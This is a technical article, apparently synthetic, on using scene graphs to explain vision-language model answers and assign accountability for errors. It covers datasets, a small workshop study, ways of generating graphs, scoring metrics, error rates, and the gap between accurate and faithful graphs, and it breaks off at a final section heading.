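# Scene graphs as an interface for explaining vision-language model outputs and assigning accountability for errors

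## Scene graphs, vision-language models and the origin of the proposal

A scene graph describes an image or video as a network in which the nodes are objects and the edges are relations between them, such as "on", "holding" or "next to". Computer vision researchers have used scene graphs since 2015, first to search image collections and later to build tests for systems that answer questions about images and videos.

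A vision-language model (VLM) takes images or video together with text, such as a photograph and a question about it, and produces text. When the answer is wrong, the text alone may not show why. In *Trust in Vision-Language Models*, Chiatti, Piccolo and colleagues (2025) suggested showing users a scene graph alongside the written answer to help with overseeing the model and assigning accountability for its mistakes. The suggestion came from a pilot workshop with eight people, who looked at design drawings of an app but did not use a working version.

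In a VLM, an encoder turns an image or the frames of a video into long lists of numbers called features. A text encoder does the same for words, although newer designs use a single encoder for both images and text. The model learns which visual features go with which words during pre-training on very large collections of images and videos paired with text. Chiatti and colleagues list four kinds of pre-training task: drawing matching images and texts together while pushing mismatched ones apart, generating images or text, matching regions of an image to words, and putting the frames of a video in order. After pre-training, a model can often answer questions on subjects it was not specially trained on.

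This procedure does not require the model to list objects and relations before it answers. Many VLMs are also closed, so outsiders can study them only by comparing inputs with outputs. A scene graph therefore has to come from an additional step, which a developer can place before, alongside or after the answer.

### What a scene graph contains

*Visual Relationship Detection using Scene Graphs* (Agarwal, Mangal and Vipul, 2020) defines a scene graph using a set C of object classes (woman, table), a set A of attribute types (red, wooden) and a set R of relationship types (on, holding). A scene graph is a pair G = (O, E). O is the set of objects in the scene, and each object is itself a pair (c, a), where c is a class from C and a is a possibly empty set of attributes from A. E is the set of edges, a subset of O × R × O, so each edge is a triple of a first object, a relation and a second object,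 for example (glass, on, table).

The order matters because most relations do not hold both ways. *A Comprehensive Survey of Scene Graphs* (Chang, Ren and colleagues, 2021) mentions systems that ignored it and could produce (car, sitting inside, dog), or turn a dog sitting inside a car into a dog driving it. In the second case, both objects are right and only the relation is wrong, an error that a list of objects would not expose.

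Grounding ties the nodes of a scene graph to places in the image. If B is the set of bounding boxes in an image (rectangles drawn around objects), a grounding is a map from O to B that gives each object its box. Agarwal and colleagues treat this map as separate from the graph, so a scene graph without boxes is still a scene graph. Chang and colleagues include the boxes in the output they expect from scene graph generation, the automatic production of a graph from an image. The boxes matter a good deal to anyone checking a graph. If a picture shows three glasses and a node labeled "glass" has no box, the reader has to guess which glass it stands for.

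Conventions also differ on attributes. The definition above stores "wooden" inside the entry for the table, whereas Chiatti and colleagues describe attributes as separate nodes. Both conventions record the same information, but a graph drawn the second way has more nodes.

In computer graphics, "scene graph" refers to a different structure, a hierarchy (often a tree) that a drawing program or game uses to organise what it displays. An operation on a parent node also applies to its children, so moving a table also moves the glass on it. The program uses this graph to produce a picture, whereas a scene graph in computer vision describes a picture that already exists.

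### From image search to video

Scene graphs were first used in computer vision as search queries. Chang and colleagues credit Johnson, Krishna and colleagues with the first formal definition, in *Image Retrieval Using Scene Graphs* (2015). Johnson's team wanted to find images by what was happening in them as well as by the objects they contained. For example, a query for a man standing on a boat is more exact than one for a man and a boat.

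*Revisiting Visual Grounding* (2019) describes the search. For each image in the collection, the system looks for the best way to assign the query graph's objects to candidate boxes. Each possible assignment has an energy, a number that is lower the better the fit. The system then ranks the images by the energy of their best assignments, lowest first. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, annotated 5,000 images with objects, attributes and relationships, 4,000 for training and 1,000 for testing. Johnson and colleagues found that their method did better than retrieval by objects alone or by low-level image features.

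The system did not analyze language, so a person had to write the query as a graph, which the system then matched to pictures. Under the proposal for VLMs, a computer would instead produce the graph and a person would compare it with the picture.

Visual Genome, a much larger dataset, extended this kind of annotation to about 108,000 images. Crowd workers wrote short descriptions of some 50 regions in each image, and Visual Genome merges the objects, attributes and relationships extracted from them into one graph per image. The average image has 35 objects, 26 attributes and 21 relationships. Thirty-five objects form 1,190 ordered pairs, but the annotations relate only about 21 of them. A missing edge may therefore mean either that the relation does not hold or that nobody recorded it.

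Hudson and Manning (2019), in *GQA*, used the Visual Genome graphs to build a test for question-answering systems. Their program followed the edges of the graphs for 113,000 images to generate 22 million questions. Each question comes with a chain of operations on the graph. For a question about the colour of the apple on the white table, the chain selects the table, confirms that it is white, follows the "on" relation to the apple and reads off the apple's colour.

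Before the graphs could be used, Hudson and Manning had to remove inaccurate or unnatural edges using object detectors, word statistics and manual curation, even though people had made the graphs. A human-made graph treated as the truth about an image is therefore likely to contain some errors.

Hudson and Manning also wanted to diagnose models' errors, and complained that earlier tests made it difficult to identify the root causes. Their chains of operations allow researchers to sort errors by the kind of reasoning a question requires. This shows a model's weaknesses over many questions, but it does not tell a user why one particular answer went wrong, which is the purpose of the later proposal.

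In a video, a triple can be true in one frame and false in the next, so a reader also has to know which moment it belongs to. The Action Genome dataset labels relationships between people and objects in individual frames from Charades, a collection of 9,848 videos of daily indoor activities with an average length of 30 seconds. According to *Language-driven Description Generation and Common Sense Reasoning for Video Action Recognition* (2025), Action Genome covers 234,000 frames and contains 1.7 million instances of 25 kinds of relationship, among objects of 35 classes. The benchmark in *STAR* (2024) combines these labels with the action labels from Charades. Its graphs are hypergraphs, in which a hyperedge can connect several people and objects, rather than just two nodes, and represent a whole action, such as putting a plate on a table.

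### A wrong answer about a table

A small invented case helps to keep the later questions apart. A photograph shows a woman who holds a plate beside a table. A glass stands on the table, and nothing else does. Someone asks a VLM what is on the table, and the model answers "a plate". The correct scene graph has four objects (woman, plate, table and glass) and these triples:

- (woman, holding, plate)
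- (woman, beside, table)
- (glass, on, table)

Hudson and Manning designed their program not to generate questions about which object is on a table, because several answers may be valid. The example here specifies that nothing else is on the table so that "a glass" is the only right answer.

The model's answer corresponds to the triple (plate, on, table), which the photograph does not support. Suppose the user also sees a scene graph. If the graph contains (plate, on, table), the user has some reason to think that the model got the plate's position wrong. If the graph instead contains (glass, on, table) and matches the photograph in every detail, the model may have recognized the scene correctly and made the error later, when it put the answer together. Or the graph may have had no connection to the answer.

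Error attribution means identifying the step of a system at which a wrong output arose, such as the step that placed the plate on the table. Accountability is the obligation of a person or organisation to explain an outcome and bear its consequences. Legal liability means that the law can require a person or organisation to pay compensation or accept a penalty for harm. A scene graph is most directly relevant to error attribution. Even if it showed conclusively that the model had misplaced the plate, that would not settle whether the developer, the company that deployed the model or the person who relied on the answer is accountable for what followed.

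### The workshop of December 2024

Chiatti, Bernardini and colleagues came to scene graphs through a literature review, *Mapping User Trust in Vision Language Models* (2025). They collected 157 candidate papers, kept the 43 that dealt with trust in VLMs, and found that very few had involved users. Researchers often used another AI model in place of the people whose trust they were studying. Scene graphs appeared in several video benchmarks, and the review argues for them because VLMs tend to rely too heavily on language and too little on what is in the image. A scene graph connects language to the image, since it can be broken down into short pieces of text (triples) whose parts refer to visible things.

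That review also contains the longer account of the workshop, including the tasks and the information sheet for participants. The workshop aimed to see how trust develops when people work with a VLM and to collect opinions on the design of a web app for future studies of the same subject. The organisers followed Mehrotra and colleagues in treating trust as a decision to delegate a task. On this view, trust is appropriate when a person correctly estimates what the system can do.

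The eight participants came from the CODE University of Applied Sciences in Berlin. Five were students of software engineering or digital design, two were professors of digital design, and one was a researcher in participatory design. They varied in their experience with chatbots, and none had significant experience with VLMs. According to the information sheet, they would attend an introductory seminar, then spend two hours on a game and a review of the app's design.

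The game used videos from STAR, and players worked in pairs. One player watched a video, read a written description of it aloud to a blindfolded partner and asked a question about it. The same player then gave the description to GPT-4o, which received only text. Finally, both players put the question to Video-LLaMA 7B, a VLM that accepts video, once with the video alone and once with the description added. Each of the five situations, one of them for practice, had three questions of increasing difficulty, about what a person did, the order of events and what the person would do next. The organisers rewrote STAR's multiple-choice questions as open questions, which made the test harder.

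The teams recorded the following shares of correct answers, in per cent:

| Type of question | Blindfolded player | GPT-4o, text only | Video-LLaMA 7B, multimodal prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 91.67 | 100 | 25 |
| Order of events | 83.33 | 75 | 33.33 |
| Prediction | 50 | 50 | 8.33 |
| Overall | 75 | 75 | 29.63 |

Each of these figures for a single type of question is a multiple of one twelfth, which suggests about a dozen answers of each type. One answer more or less would then shift a figure by about eight percentage points. Video-LLaMA's overall score is 29.63%, but the three scores above it average 22.22%. Eight correct answers out of 36 would give 22.22%, and eight out of 27 would give 29.63%, so the overall figure may leave out some answers. Chiatti and colleagues do not explain the difference.

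The columns are also not directly comparable. The blindfolded players and GPT-4o worked from a description that sometimes contained the answer. One description mentioned a person who takes two bottles from a fridge and puts them on the stove, and the question was what the person did after taking the bottles. Video-LLaMA had to rely on the video, at least when the players gave it no description. GPT-4o's score therefore measures reading comprehension, and neither model's results indicate how well the VLMs of late 2026 perform.

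The players' notes on Video-LLaMA are more useful here than its score. The model often mentioned objects that were not in the video. Some answers contradicted themselves. One said that the plate was on the table at the end and that the person was still holding it. This is close to the invented case above, and a graph with both (plate, on, table) and (person, holding, plate) for the same moment would make the conflict easy to see. Other failures would be harder to show in a graph. The model frequently described the video in general terms without answering the question, and it sometimes kept repeating one sentence. The players came to distrust it and suggested dropping it from future versions of the game. They found GPT-4o's answers "more believable", even when they were incorrect, which suggests a risk of over-reliance (accepting a model's answer when it is wrong).

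The game did not use scene graphs. STAR provides them for its videos, frame by frame, and Chiatti and colleagues give this as a reason for choosing the dataset, with later studies in mind. But those graphs come from the dataset's annotations, so they would have shown the players nothing about what Video-LLaMA had perceived.

Graphs appeared only in the second part of the workshop, when participants reviewed mock-ups of the app and answered questions through Mentimeter, an online polling tool. One page had a field for the VLM's written answer and another for a scene graph, which the VLM would add on request. Participants rated the two as equally important, and 71% preferred to have both on a single page. The text of neither account of the workshop gives the number of people who answered this question. There were at most eight, so the figure probably means five out of seven, the only combination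 that comes to 71%.

The participants also wanted that page to let them zoom into the graph and drag its parts around, and to use colours to mark the type and importance of nodes and edges. They asked for a scrolling sidebar and explanatory pop-ups.

On another page of the mock-ups, users were asked to rate the model's responses. The participants ranked rating the graph below rating the text, and they preferred annotating single nodes and edges to giving the whole graph one mark. This makes sense in the case of the woman and the plate, where a low mark for the graph would not show which edge was wrong. When asked "How likely are you to use this app based on the mockup?", the participants were neutral because they saw no benefit in it outside research, though they thought it could support studies like the one they had just taken part in.

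At the workshop, Chiatti and colleagues collected the opinions of eight people from one university, most of them with some training in design or software. People with such training may well find a network diagram easier to read than the general public would. The participants were shown a graph in a mock-up and did not use a working interactive one. Chiatti and colleagues did not test whether the participants understood the graph, or whether a graph helped anyone notice or explain a wrong answer. They themselves call the sample small and homogeneous, and say its size limits how far the findings generalise.

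They are equally cautious about accountability, writing that graphs "could provide an interpretable interface to help assign accountability in cases of error". They add that graphs could enhance responsible human oversight, meaning a person's ability to understand, question, correct or stop a system while it is in use. The statement appears in the discussion of the results and is based on the participants' liking for graphs with zoom, dragging and colour. The participants' tasks did not address accountability, so the statement is not a finding about it. The case for graphs in the longer review's list of requirements is more modest, namely that they may engage users and let researchers collect feedback on individual nodes and edges.

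The proposal to use scene graphs to assign accountability for errors depends on three claims, each of which needs its own evidence beyond people's liking for graphs. The first is that a scene graph shows what the model perceived. Comparing the graph with the photograph cannot establish this, because a graph can describe the photograph correctly and still differ from what the model used to reach its answer. The second is that interactive features such as zooming, dragging and colour help people understand a graph. The only evidence from the workshop is that participants requested these features. The third is that graphs support oversight and error attribution, meaning that people with a graph catch more wrong answers than people without one, and can find the step at which a wrong answer arose.

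## Obtaining a graph from a vision-language model

The additional step that produces a scene graph can take five forms. A developer can ask the VLM for a graph, extract triples from its written answer, run a different program on the image, have a model answer from a graph without the image, or train the VLM to go through objects and relations as it reasons. Two of these methods can produce identical graphs of a photograph even though the graphs record what different systems perceived. In the example from the previous section, a woman holds a plate beside a table with only a glass on it, and the VLM answers "a plate" when asked what is on the table.

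### Asking the model for a graph

The simplest method is to prompt the model for a graph. *Are Vision Language Models Cross-Cultural Theory of Mind Reasoners?* (2025) contains a typical pair of prompts. The first gives the model the image and the question, with an instruction to write a scene graph of the relevant objects, attributes and relationships in JSON, a text format that programs can read. The second gives it the image, the question and the new graph, with an instruction to answer the question. For the example photograph, the model might first return three nodes (woman, plate, table) and the triples (woman, beside, table) and (plate, on, table). It would then probably answer "a plate".

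This graph records what the answering VLM perceives, as far as a written prompt can elicit it. During the second prompt, however, the model still has the image and can use details that the graph lacks. In *Generative Visual Commonsense Answering and Explaining with Generative Scene Graph Constructing* (2025), a system generated a graph of a person with a tie and a uniform, then explained its answer by mentioning a badge that was not in the graph. The paper treats this as a strength because the badge was important to the inference, but a user tracing an error through that graph would have missed the badge.

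A developer can also ask for the graph after the answer. This produces a post-hoc graph, which is one generated alongside or after an answer that the model did not compute from it. The on-request graph in the Berlin mock-ups would have been of this kind. If the earlier answer is still in the prompt, the model may write (plate, on, table) merely to agree with it.

Asking a VLM for a scene graph before it answers changes its answers. Bansal, Kapoor and Pandey (2026), in *Zero-Shot Vision Language Reasoning via Dual-layer Scene Graph Chain of Thoughts*, prompted LLaVA-1.5, an older open model, for two graphs of each image. One covered the whole image. For the other, the model listed objects with their attributes and relations, then cut the list down to what the question needed. On WHOOPS!, a test of images that defy common sense, the 13-billion-parameter version answered 59.18% of questions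 correctly without a graph and 66.08% with the question-specific graph. Adding the whole-image graph lowered this to 64.52%, but raised the score on another test, SEED, from 56% to 58%. An interface that obtains its graph this way therefore explains a modified system, whose answers differ from those the VLM would give without the graph.

Bansal and colleagues also tested the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5, but the larger version produced all the graphs. A person using the smaller model in this setup would therefore see a graph of what the larger model detected.

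### Parsing the written answer

A parser is a program that breaks sentences into parts, and some parsers turn text directly into triples. In the example, the parser receives the question "What is on the table?" and the answer "a plate", and returns (plate, on, table). It needs the question because the answer alone would give only a single node. The woman and the glass are not in the graph because the VLM's answer did not include them.

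A graph parsed from the VLM's written answer matches that answer by construction, so it cannot show whether the VLM recognized the glass and then named the wrong object. The parser also adds errors. For example, "the woman is beside the table with a plate" does not specify whether the plate goes with the woman or the table, so the parser may attach it to the wrong one.

Parsing is more useful for long answers. Once a parser has turned an answer like Video-LLaMA's self-contradictory one about the plate into triples, a program can search for conflicting pairs. *Real-Time And Efficient Scene Graph Generation for Real-World Applications* (Neau, 2025) uses graphs from text to help measure how informative the relations in a graph are.

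### Running a separate generator

Researchers worked on scene graph generation for years before VLMs became common, and many of their generators have two stages. A detector draws boxes around the objects it finds, then a second component predicts a relation for each pair of boxes. The only input is the photograph, so in the example a good generator would return the woman, plate, table and glass with the three correct triples, while the VLM's answer would still be "a plate".

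This correct graph shows what the generator detected in the photograph. Because the two systems share only the photograph, the graph is no evidence that the VLM recognized the glass. A disagreement between the generator and the VLM is a good reason to look at the photograph again, but it does not show how the VLM went wrong.

The second opinion may also be poor. According to Neau, real-world use of scene graphs remained limited because generators do badly on images unlike those in their training data. The number of possible triples also grows with the square of the number of objects, and many of the predicted relations are uninformative. *A Closer Look at Dynamic Scene Graph Generation* (Cui, Bhoi and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) adds that two-stage systems depend entirely on the detector, so if it misses the glass, no later step can place the glass on the table.

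Some systems combine a detector with a VLM. In *Open World Scene Graph Generation using Vision Language Models* (2025), the detector Grounding-DINO proposes the objects, a VLM names the relations between pairs of them, and a third model compares the resulting words by similarity of meaning. The graph's nodes therefore reflect what the detector perceived, while its edges reflect what the VLM perceived. The paper warns that errors can enter at several stages and leaves measuring each component's share of them to future work.

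A generator can also learn from a VLM. In *SenBen*, Akyon and Temizel (2026) wanted a small model that could describe violence, nudity, drug use and other sensitive content in films. They collected 13,999 frames, about half of them sensitive, from 157 films and had Gemini 3 Pro draft a scene graph for each frame. Akyon alone reviewed and corrected the labels, so the dataset has no measure of agreement between reviewers. The vocabulary has 25 object classes, 28 attributes (including pain, fear and aggression) and 14 relations. The graphs are small, with an average of 3.4 objects and 2.5 relations per frame.

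The student model, which learns to reproduce the corrected labels, has 241 million parameters and needs 733 milliseconds per frame on a single graphics card. It writes its graph as text, and two changes to its training helped most. The first was to number objects of the same class, so that the second man in a frame is "male:1" in every part of the output. The other was an extra penalty for missing rare but important words. Ordinary training gives every word equal weight, and "stabbing" is much rarer than coordinates and punctuation. Akyon and Temizel therefore minimise

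L = L_CE + λ(1 − R_s)^γ

where L_CE is the ordinary training loss, R_s is the average probability that the model gives to the correct sensitive words, and λ and γ set the strength of the penalty. Without the numbering, the model's overall recall fell by 3.8 percentage points, and without the penalty it fell by 3.4.

For a new frame, the graph shows what the student model detects, even though the model was trained on Gemini's drafts and Akyon's corrections. A separate part of the student model produces the label "violence" from the image features, without receiving the graph. This is relevant to Akyon and Temizel's claim that the graph is itself the explanation.

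### Answering from the graph alone

The methods so far let the answering model use the image. A developer can prevent this by giving the model only the question and an intermediate graph, which is a graph produced before the answer and given to the part of the system that answers. In *360° Image Perception with MLLMs* (2026), the system writes out a graph as lists of nodes, attributes and spatial relations, and a VLM chooses an answer from this text without seeing the image. If the graph lacks the necessary information, the model has to reply that it cannot answer, and the system then gives it the image.

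In the example, the first step turns the photograph into triples, and the second uses the triples and the question to produce an answer. If the graph contains (plate, on, table), the second step will answer "a plate", and the mistake lies in the graph. The mistake lies in the second step if the answer is still "a plate" when the graph contains (glass, on, table). The graph records the perception of whatever produced it, which may be the same VLM, and is the second step's only source of information about the photograph. The second step can still guess from general knowledge, such as the fact that plates are often on tables. If the system falls back on the image, the graph is no longer the only source of information about the photograph, so an interface would have to show whether the system used the image for each answer.

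The division also fails if the model decides the answer in the first step, while building the graph. The prompt in *How Well Do Vision-Language Scene Graphs Serve as Memory* (2026) includes a question as context but repeatedly tells the model not to answer it and to list only what is visible in the current image.

An answering step that does not receive the image has only the graph's information about it. Cui and colleagues measured how the choice of graph affects accuracy, using 1,000 multiple-choice questions about 200 videos from Action Genome. A language model answered 63.8% of the questions correctly with human-annotated graphs, 48.9% with graphs from their best generator, and 36.2% with graphs from an earlier generator called OED. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the questions from both the videos and the annotated graphs, which may favour the annotated graphs. Despite this possible advantage,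 more than a third of the answers based on the annotated graphs were wrong, though some questions deliberately called for inferences beyond looking up an edge.

### Training the model to reason through a graph

Several research groups train VLMs to go through objects and relations before they answer. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Scene Graph Thinking*, began by building graphs automatically:

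1. A 72-billion-parameter VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, finds the main objects in an image and gives each a box and attributes.
2. The program enlarges the region inside each box and has the same VLM look for parts, such as a handle or a number plate.
3. Two further models estimate how far each object is from the camera.
4. The program adds relations, using the boxes, distances and parts already found.

A language model then picked nodes and edges from these graphs and wrote questions, answers and worked reasoning. Filtering left 120,000 training examples. Yang and colleagues trained smaller VLMs, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, on these examples. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several attempts and training makes the higher-reward ones more likely. An attempt earned reward for a correct answer, for the right format, for mentioning objects relevant to the question,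 and for boxes whose contents another VLM judged to match their descriptions.

For the example photograph, the trained model receives the image and the question and might write that it observes a table with a glass on it, giving a box and a distance for each, before it answers "a glass". If it instead wrote that a plate was on the table, the user could see that the plate's box lay around the woman's hand. The same model produces both the description and the answer. The description is not quite a graph, because the objects carry tags that a program can read but the relations between them are in ordinary prose. An interface would still have to parse the edges.

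The relations also received less direct training than the objects. Yang and colleagues gave no reward for individual edges because several relations can be valid for one pair of objects. An attempt that drew correct boxes around the plate and the table and then described the plate as being on the table would receive the full reward for its boxes. It would lose reward only for including the irrelevant plate and for giving the wrong final answer.

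On VStarBench, a test of small details in high-resolution images, the 3-billion-parameter model improved from 75.4% to 89.0%. The first stage of training accounted for 7.8 points of this gain. When Yang and colleagues trained the model on the same examples without the worked reasoning, it still gained 3.7 points, so roughly half of the first-stage improvement did not depend on learning to write out the objects.

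Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SceneAlign*, use graphs to show a model what bad reasoning looks like. GPT-4o produces a graph for an image and a question, and the model in training writes out reasoning based on it. The program finds the part of the graph that the reasoning mentions and damages it in one of four ways. If the reasoning relied on (glass, on, table), the results could be:

- **Swap:** (table, on, glass), with subject and object exchanged.
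- **Replace:** (plate, on, table), with another object from the same photograph in place of the glass.
- **Shorten:** no glass, or no edge between the glass and the table.
- **Overthink:** an extra, irrelevant element from elsewhere in the graph, such as the woman.

The model then writes a second line of reasoning from the damaged graph. To avoid examples that are too easy or too similar, the program compares the damaged graph with the correct one by their Jaccard overlap, which is the number of items they share divided by the number of distinct items across both. Items are attributes and ordered pairs of objects. The correct example graph has three pairs: (woman, plate), (woman, table) and (glass, table). After the swap, two of these remain and (table, glass) is new, so the overlap is 2/4, or 0.5. Wang and colleagues keep graphs with an overlap between 0.3 and 0.7 and choose three varied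 ones per question. Direct Preference Optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse outputs, then makes the good reasoning more probable relative to the bad.

On HallusionBench, which tests whether models describe things that are not there, training raised the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL's score from 34.28% to 58.25%. Training on the good reasoning alone raised it to 53.28%, so the damaged graphs added about five points. They made almost no difference on GQA, the test Hudson and Manning built from scene graphs, where the same model went from 69.40% to 69.60%. The trained model writes its reasoning in prose, and the graphs used to train it record GPT-4o's perception of the images. Wang and colleagues accept small mistakes in those graphs because the model also has the image and can correct them.

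Other systems come closer to producing a graph that an interface could display. *SpatialThinker* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to reason with a question-focused subgraph, which contains only the objects and relations relevant to a question. For the question about the table, the correct subgraph would contain the glass, the table and the edge between them. *MomaGraph* (2025) trains a 7-billion-parameter VLM to write graphs for robots that plan household tasks, after finding that open VLMs had limited ability to produce accurate ones.

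### Scoring a generated graph

Researchers usually score a graph against a human-annotated one. Triple matching is the rule for deciding whether a predicted triple counts as found. In the strict form, the subject, relation and object labels must all match the annotation. If the test includes grounding, the predicted and annotated boxes must also overlap enough. The usual measure of overlap is the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together, with 0.5 as a common minimum.

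A generator normally ranks its triples by confidence. Recall at K is the share of annotated triples that appear among the first K predictions:

R@K = (annotated triples matched by the first K predictions) / (all annotated triples)

Suppose a generator returns (woman, holding, plate), (plate, on, table), (glass, on, table) and (woman, next to, table), in that order. The annotation has three triples, so recall at 1 is 1/3 and recall at 3 is 2/3. Recall at 4 is still 2/3, because the annotation has "beside" instead of "next to". The false triple (plate, on, table) does not lower recall. A generator can raise its recall by returning more triples, which is one reason Cui and colleagues give for adding precision, the share of predicted triples that are correct.

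Mean recall at K keeps common relations from dominating the score by calculating recall separately for each relation and averaging the results. If a test set contains 90 "on" edges and 10 "holding" edges, a generator that finds every "on" edge and no "holding" edges has an overall recall of 90% and a mean recall of 50%. Mean recall does not count false triples either.

These measures work best when the generator must choose from the same fixed list of words as the annotators. When a VLM has an open vocabulary, strict triple matching rejects synonyms, and recall at K gives no credit for correct relations that nobody annotated, such as (table, under, glass). Mean recall no longer has an obvious list of relations to average over. If "beside" and "next to" count as two relations, each gets as much weight as "on", however rare the two are.

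Researchers have tried several ways to handle variation in wording when evaluating graphs. Akyon and Temizel accept listed synonyms and allow certain relations to run in either direction. *Open-World 3D Scene Graph Generation for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning* (2025) matches free wording to fixed labels by comparing numerical representations of the words, although words with opposite meanings, such as "left" and "right", can have similar representations. In *VIZOR* (2026), three people examined every node and edge, and an item counted as correct if two of them agreed. This method handles synonyms well but measures only precision, because the judges are not asked what is missing from the graph.

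Cui and colleagues used a VLM to judge the triples missing from the annotations. In a test on single triples, two models with about 8 billion parameters accepted at least 96.4% of the annotated triples and rejected at least 98.1% of deliberately false ones. The same kind of model did much worse when it had to list all the relations in a video. VLMs seem considerably better at checking a proposed triple than at producing a complete graph.

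### What current models get right and wrong

Akyon and Temizel gave several VLMs the same prompt and scored their graphs on 2,000 film frames. The overall score in the table is F1 (which combines precision and recall) averaged over content labels, objects, attributes and relations. Both columns use a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Overall F1 | Object recall |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.647 | 0.295 |
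| SenBen student (241 million parameters) | 0.428 | 0.420 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.404 | 0.082 |
| GLM-4.6V | 0.364 | 0.123 |
| GPT-5.2 (medium reasoning) | 0.362 | 0.072 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.340 | 0.104 |

Gemini 3 Pro has an advantage because it drafted the labels that became the standard. The other VLMs' low object recall may understate how many objects they recognized, since an object counts only if its box overlaps the annotated box by at least 0.5, and the Claude models have no built-in ability to draw boxes. Claude Opus 4.6, with a recall of 0.082, may have recognized more than 8.2% of the objects. The student is better at locating objects but poor at relations, with a relation recall of 0.24 compared with Gemini's 0.73. In the example, it would be more likely to find the glass and the table than to connect them.

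For videos, Cui and colleagues tested two smaller commercial models from 2026 without special training. Their judge accepted 55.4% of the first ten triples from GPT-5.6 Luna and 57.6% of those from Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Most of the rejected triples were correct except for their start or end times. Recall at 10 was 24.5% for Luna and 27.3% for Flash-Lite, compared with 46.6% for a model they had trained for the task. Part of that gap arises because the commercial models choose different relations from those the annotators preferred.

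*SceneGraphVLM* (2026), which also deals with video, reports much lower scores under different scoring rules. GPT-5.4-mini reached an F1 of 0.186 for objects and 0.038 for relations under strict matching, and 0.265 and 0.050 under a more lenient rule. Cui and colleagues used different models and tests, so the gap between their figures and these cannot be attributed to scoring alone. But a developer who quotes one number for the accuracy of VLM-generated graphs should also state the vocabulary and the matching rule.

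Three kinds of error recur in this research, and each would affect the example differently.

**Omitted objects.** *Measuring Image-Relation Alignment* (2025) found that VLMs struggle to name the relation between two objects when one is much smaller than the other, and links this to their difficulty perceiving small objects. A glass on a large table is an example. The models that Cui and colleagues trained mostly missed relations that were brief or relatively uninformative. Users can easily overlook an omission because nothing in the graph indicates it.

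**Vague relations.** In *Seeing Beyond the Scene*, Liang, Cai and colleagues (2025) give the example of a baseball "in front of" a player who is catching it. The relation is true but doesn't help answer who is trying to catch the ball. They prompt the VLM first for positions, then for the elements that matter to the scene, and finally for the subject, action and object of each interaction. In the photograph of the table, (plate, near, woman) would be similarly vague, because it doesn't specify whether she is holding the plate or has put it down.

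VLMs can also reverse a relation by confusing its subject and object, particularly for human actions. In an example from *Measuring Image-Relation Alignment* with a person and a surfboard, the models had trouble if the prompt named the surfboard first. The paper adds that the problem is difficult to quantify because not every pair has a usual order. A reader would spot the error in (plate, holding, woman) at once, but would have more trouble noticing a reversed "behind" or "looking at".

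### How errors add up across a graph

Yang and colleagues report the highest accuracy of any work discussed here. Gemini 3 Pro checked 22,029 nodes and 26,283 edges in 1,000 unfiltered graphs from their automatic pipeline, and marked 94.5% of the nodes and 92.9% of the edges as correct. About half of the node errors were attributes that did not fit the image, and more than half of the edge errors were invalid relations.

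Even at these rates, most graphs of moderate size would contain a mistake. Take a graph with 10 nodes and 12 edges, and suppose that every error is independent of the others. The probability that everything in the graph is correct is

0.945¹⁰ × 0.929¹² ≈ 0.568 × 0.413 ≈ 0.23

or about 23%. The example graph, with four nodes and three edges, would be wholly correct about 64% of the time. For a graph of 22 nodes and 26 edges, the average size in the sample, the figure is about 4%.

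But the errors are probably not independent. If the pipeline mistakes the glass for a vase, the edge between the glass and the table is likely to be wrong as well, especially since the pipeline builds its edges from the nodes. Dark or crowded images probably also produce many errors at once, while simple ones produce none. When errors cluster, more graphs are free of them than the calculation gives. Given only the two average rates, the share of wholly correct graphs could be anywhere from zero to 92.9%. The average number of errors is the same however they are distributed. For 10 nodes and 12 edges, it is 0.55 + 0.85, or about 1.4 per graph.

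"Wholly correct" here means only that nothing in the graph is false. Yang and colleagues did not measure recall, because listing every object and part in an image is impractical. A graph that omitted the glass in the photograph could therefore still count as wholly correct.

The rates also do not carry over to other models. Yang and colleagues built a pipeline of several programs around a 72-billion-parameter VLM because they considered existing VLMs unreliable at fine detail, depth and relations. The rates describe that pipeline, not the smaller models trained on its output or a commercial VLM that receives a single prompt. The judge was another VLM, and people might have been stricter or more lenient. To estimate how often a particular VLM's graphs are right, a developer would need people to check a sample of that model's graphs, on the kind of images its users submit, and to count missing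 objects as well as false ones.

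## Checking whether the graph reflects what the model used

The error rates in the previous section come from comparing graphs with images, so they measure how accurate the graphs are. Someone who oversees a VLM also needs to know whether a graph is faithful, meaning that it matches what the model used to reach its answer. Comparing the graph with the image cannot show this, because a graph can be faithful whether or not it matches the image.

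### Accurate graphs and faithful graphs

In every cell of the table below, the woman holds the plate, only the glass is on the table, and the VLM answers "a plate".

| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| **Accurate** | The graph contains (glass, on, table). The model detected the glass on the table but named the wrong object when it put the answer together. | The graph contains (glass, on, table). The model placed the plate on the table, or guessed that a table would have a plate on it. |
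| **Inaccurate** | The graph contains (plate, on, table). The model placed the plate on the table and answered accordingly. | The graph contains (plate, on, table). The model guessed "a plate" from the question alone and then wrote a triple to agree with its answer. |

Real graphs can fall between the columns, since a model may use one triple and none of the others.

The accurate but unfaithful graph is the most misleading one for overseers. They will find nothing wrong when they check it against the photograph, and will reasonably conclude that the model perceived the scene correctly and made its error in the final step. A developer who acts on that conclusion will work on the wrong step. The inaccurate graphs at least contain a visible mistake, which is a reason to doubt the model.

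An unfaithful graph, one that doesn't reflect what the model used, is worse when the answer is right. For example, a model may guess "a glass" because glasses are often on tables, while a correct graph appears next to the answer. Both pass every check against the photograph, so the user has good reason to trust the model with the next picture, where the same guess may be wrong. More accurate graph generators do not solve this problem, because they remove the visible mistakes without making the graph faithful.

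*Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI* (Agarwal, 2025) gives a hypothetical medical example. A model receives a chest X-ray and a patient's notes and diagnoses pneumonia, relying on the words "common cold" and making no use of the X-ray. One tool highlights areas of the lungs and another highlights words in the notes, so a clinician would wrongly assume that the diagnosis rested on both.

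Researchers use "faithfulness" inconsistently. *Journey Before Destination* (Uppaal, Htut and colleagues, 2025) measures "visual faithfulness" by checking whether the perception steps in a model's written reasoning match the image, which is accuracy under the definitions above.

### Whether the graph is itself the explanation

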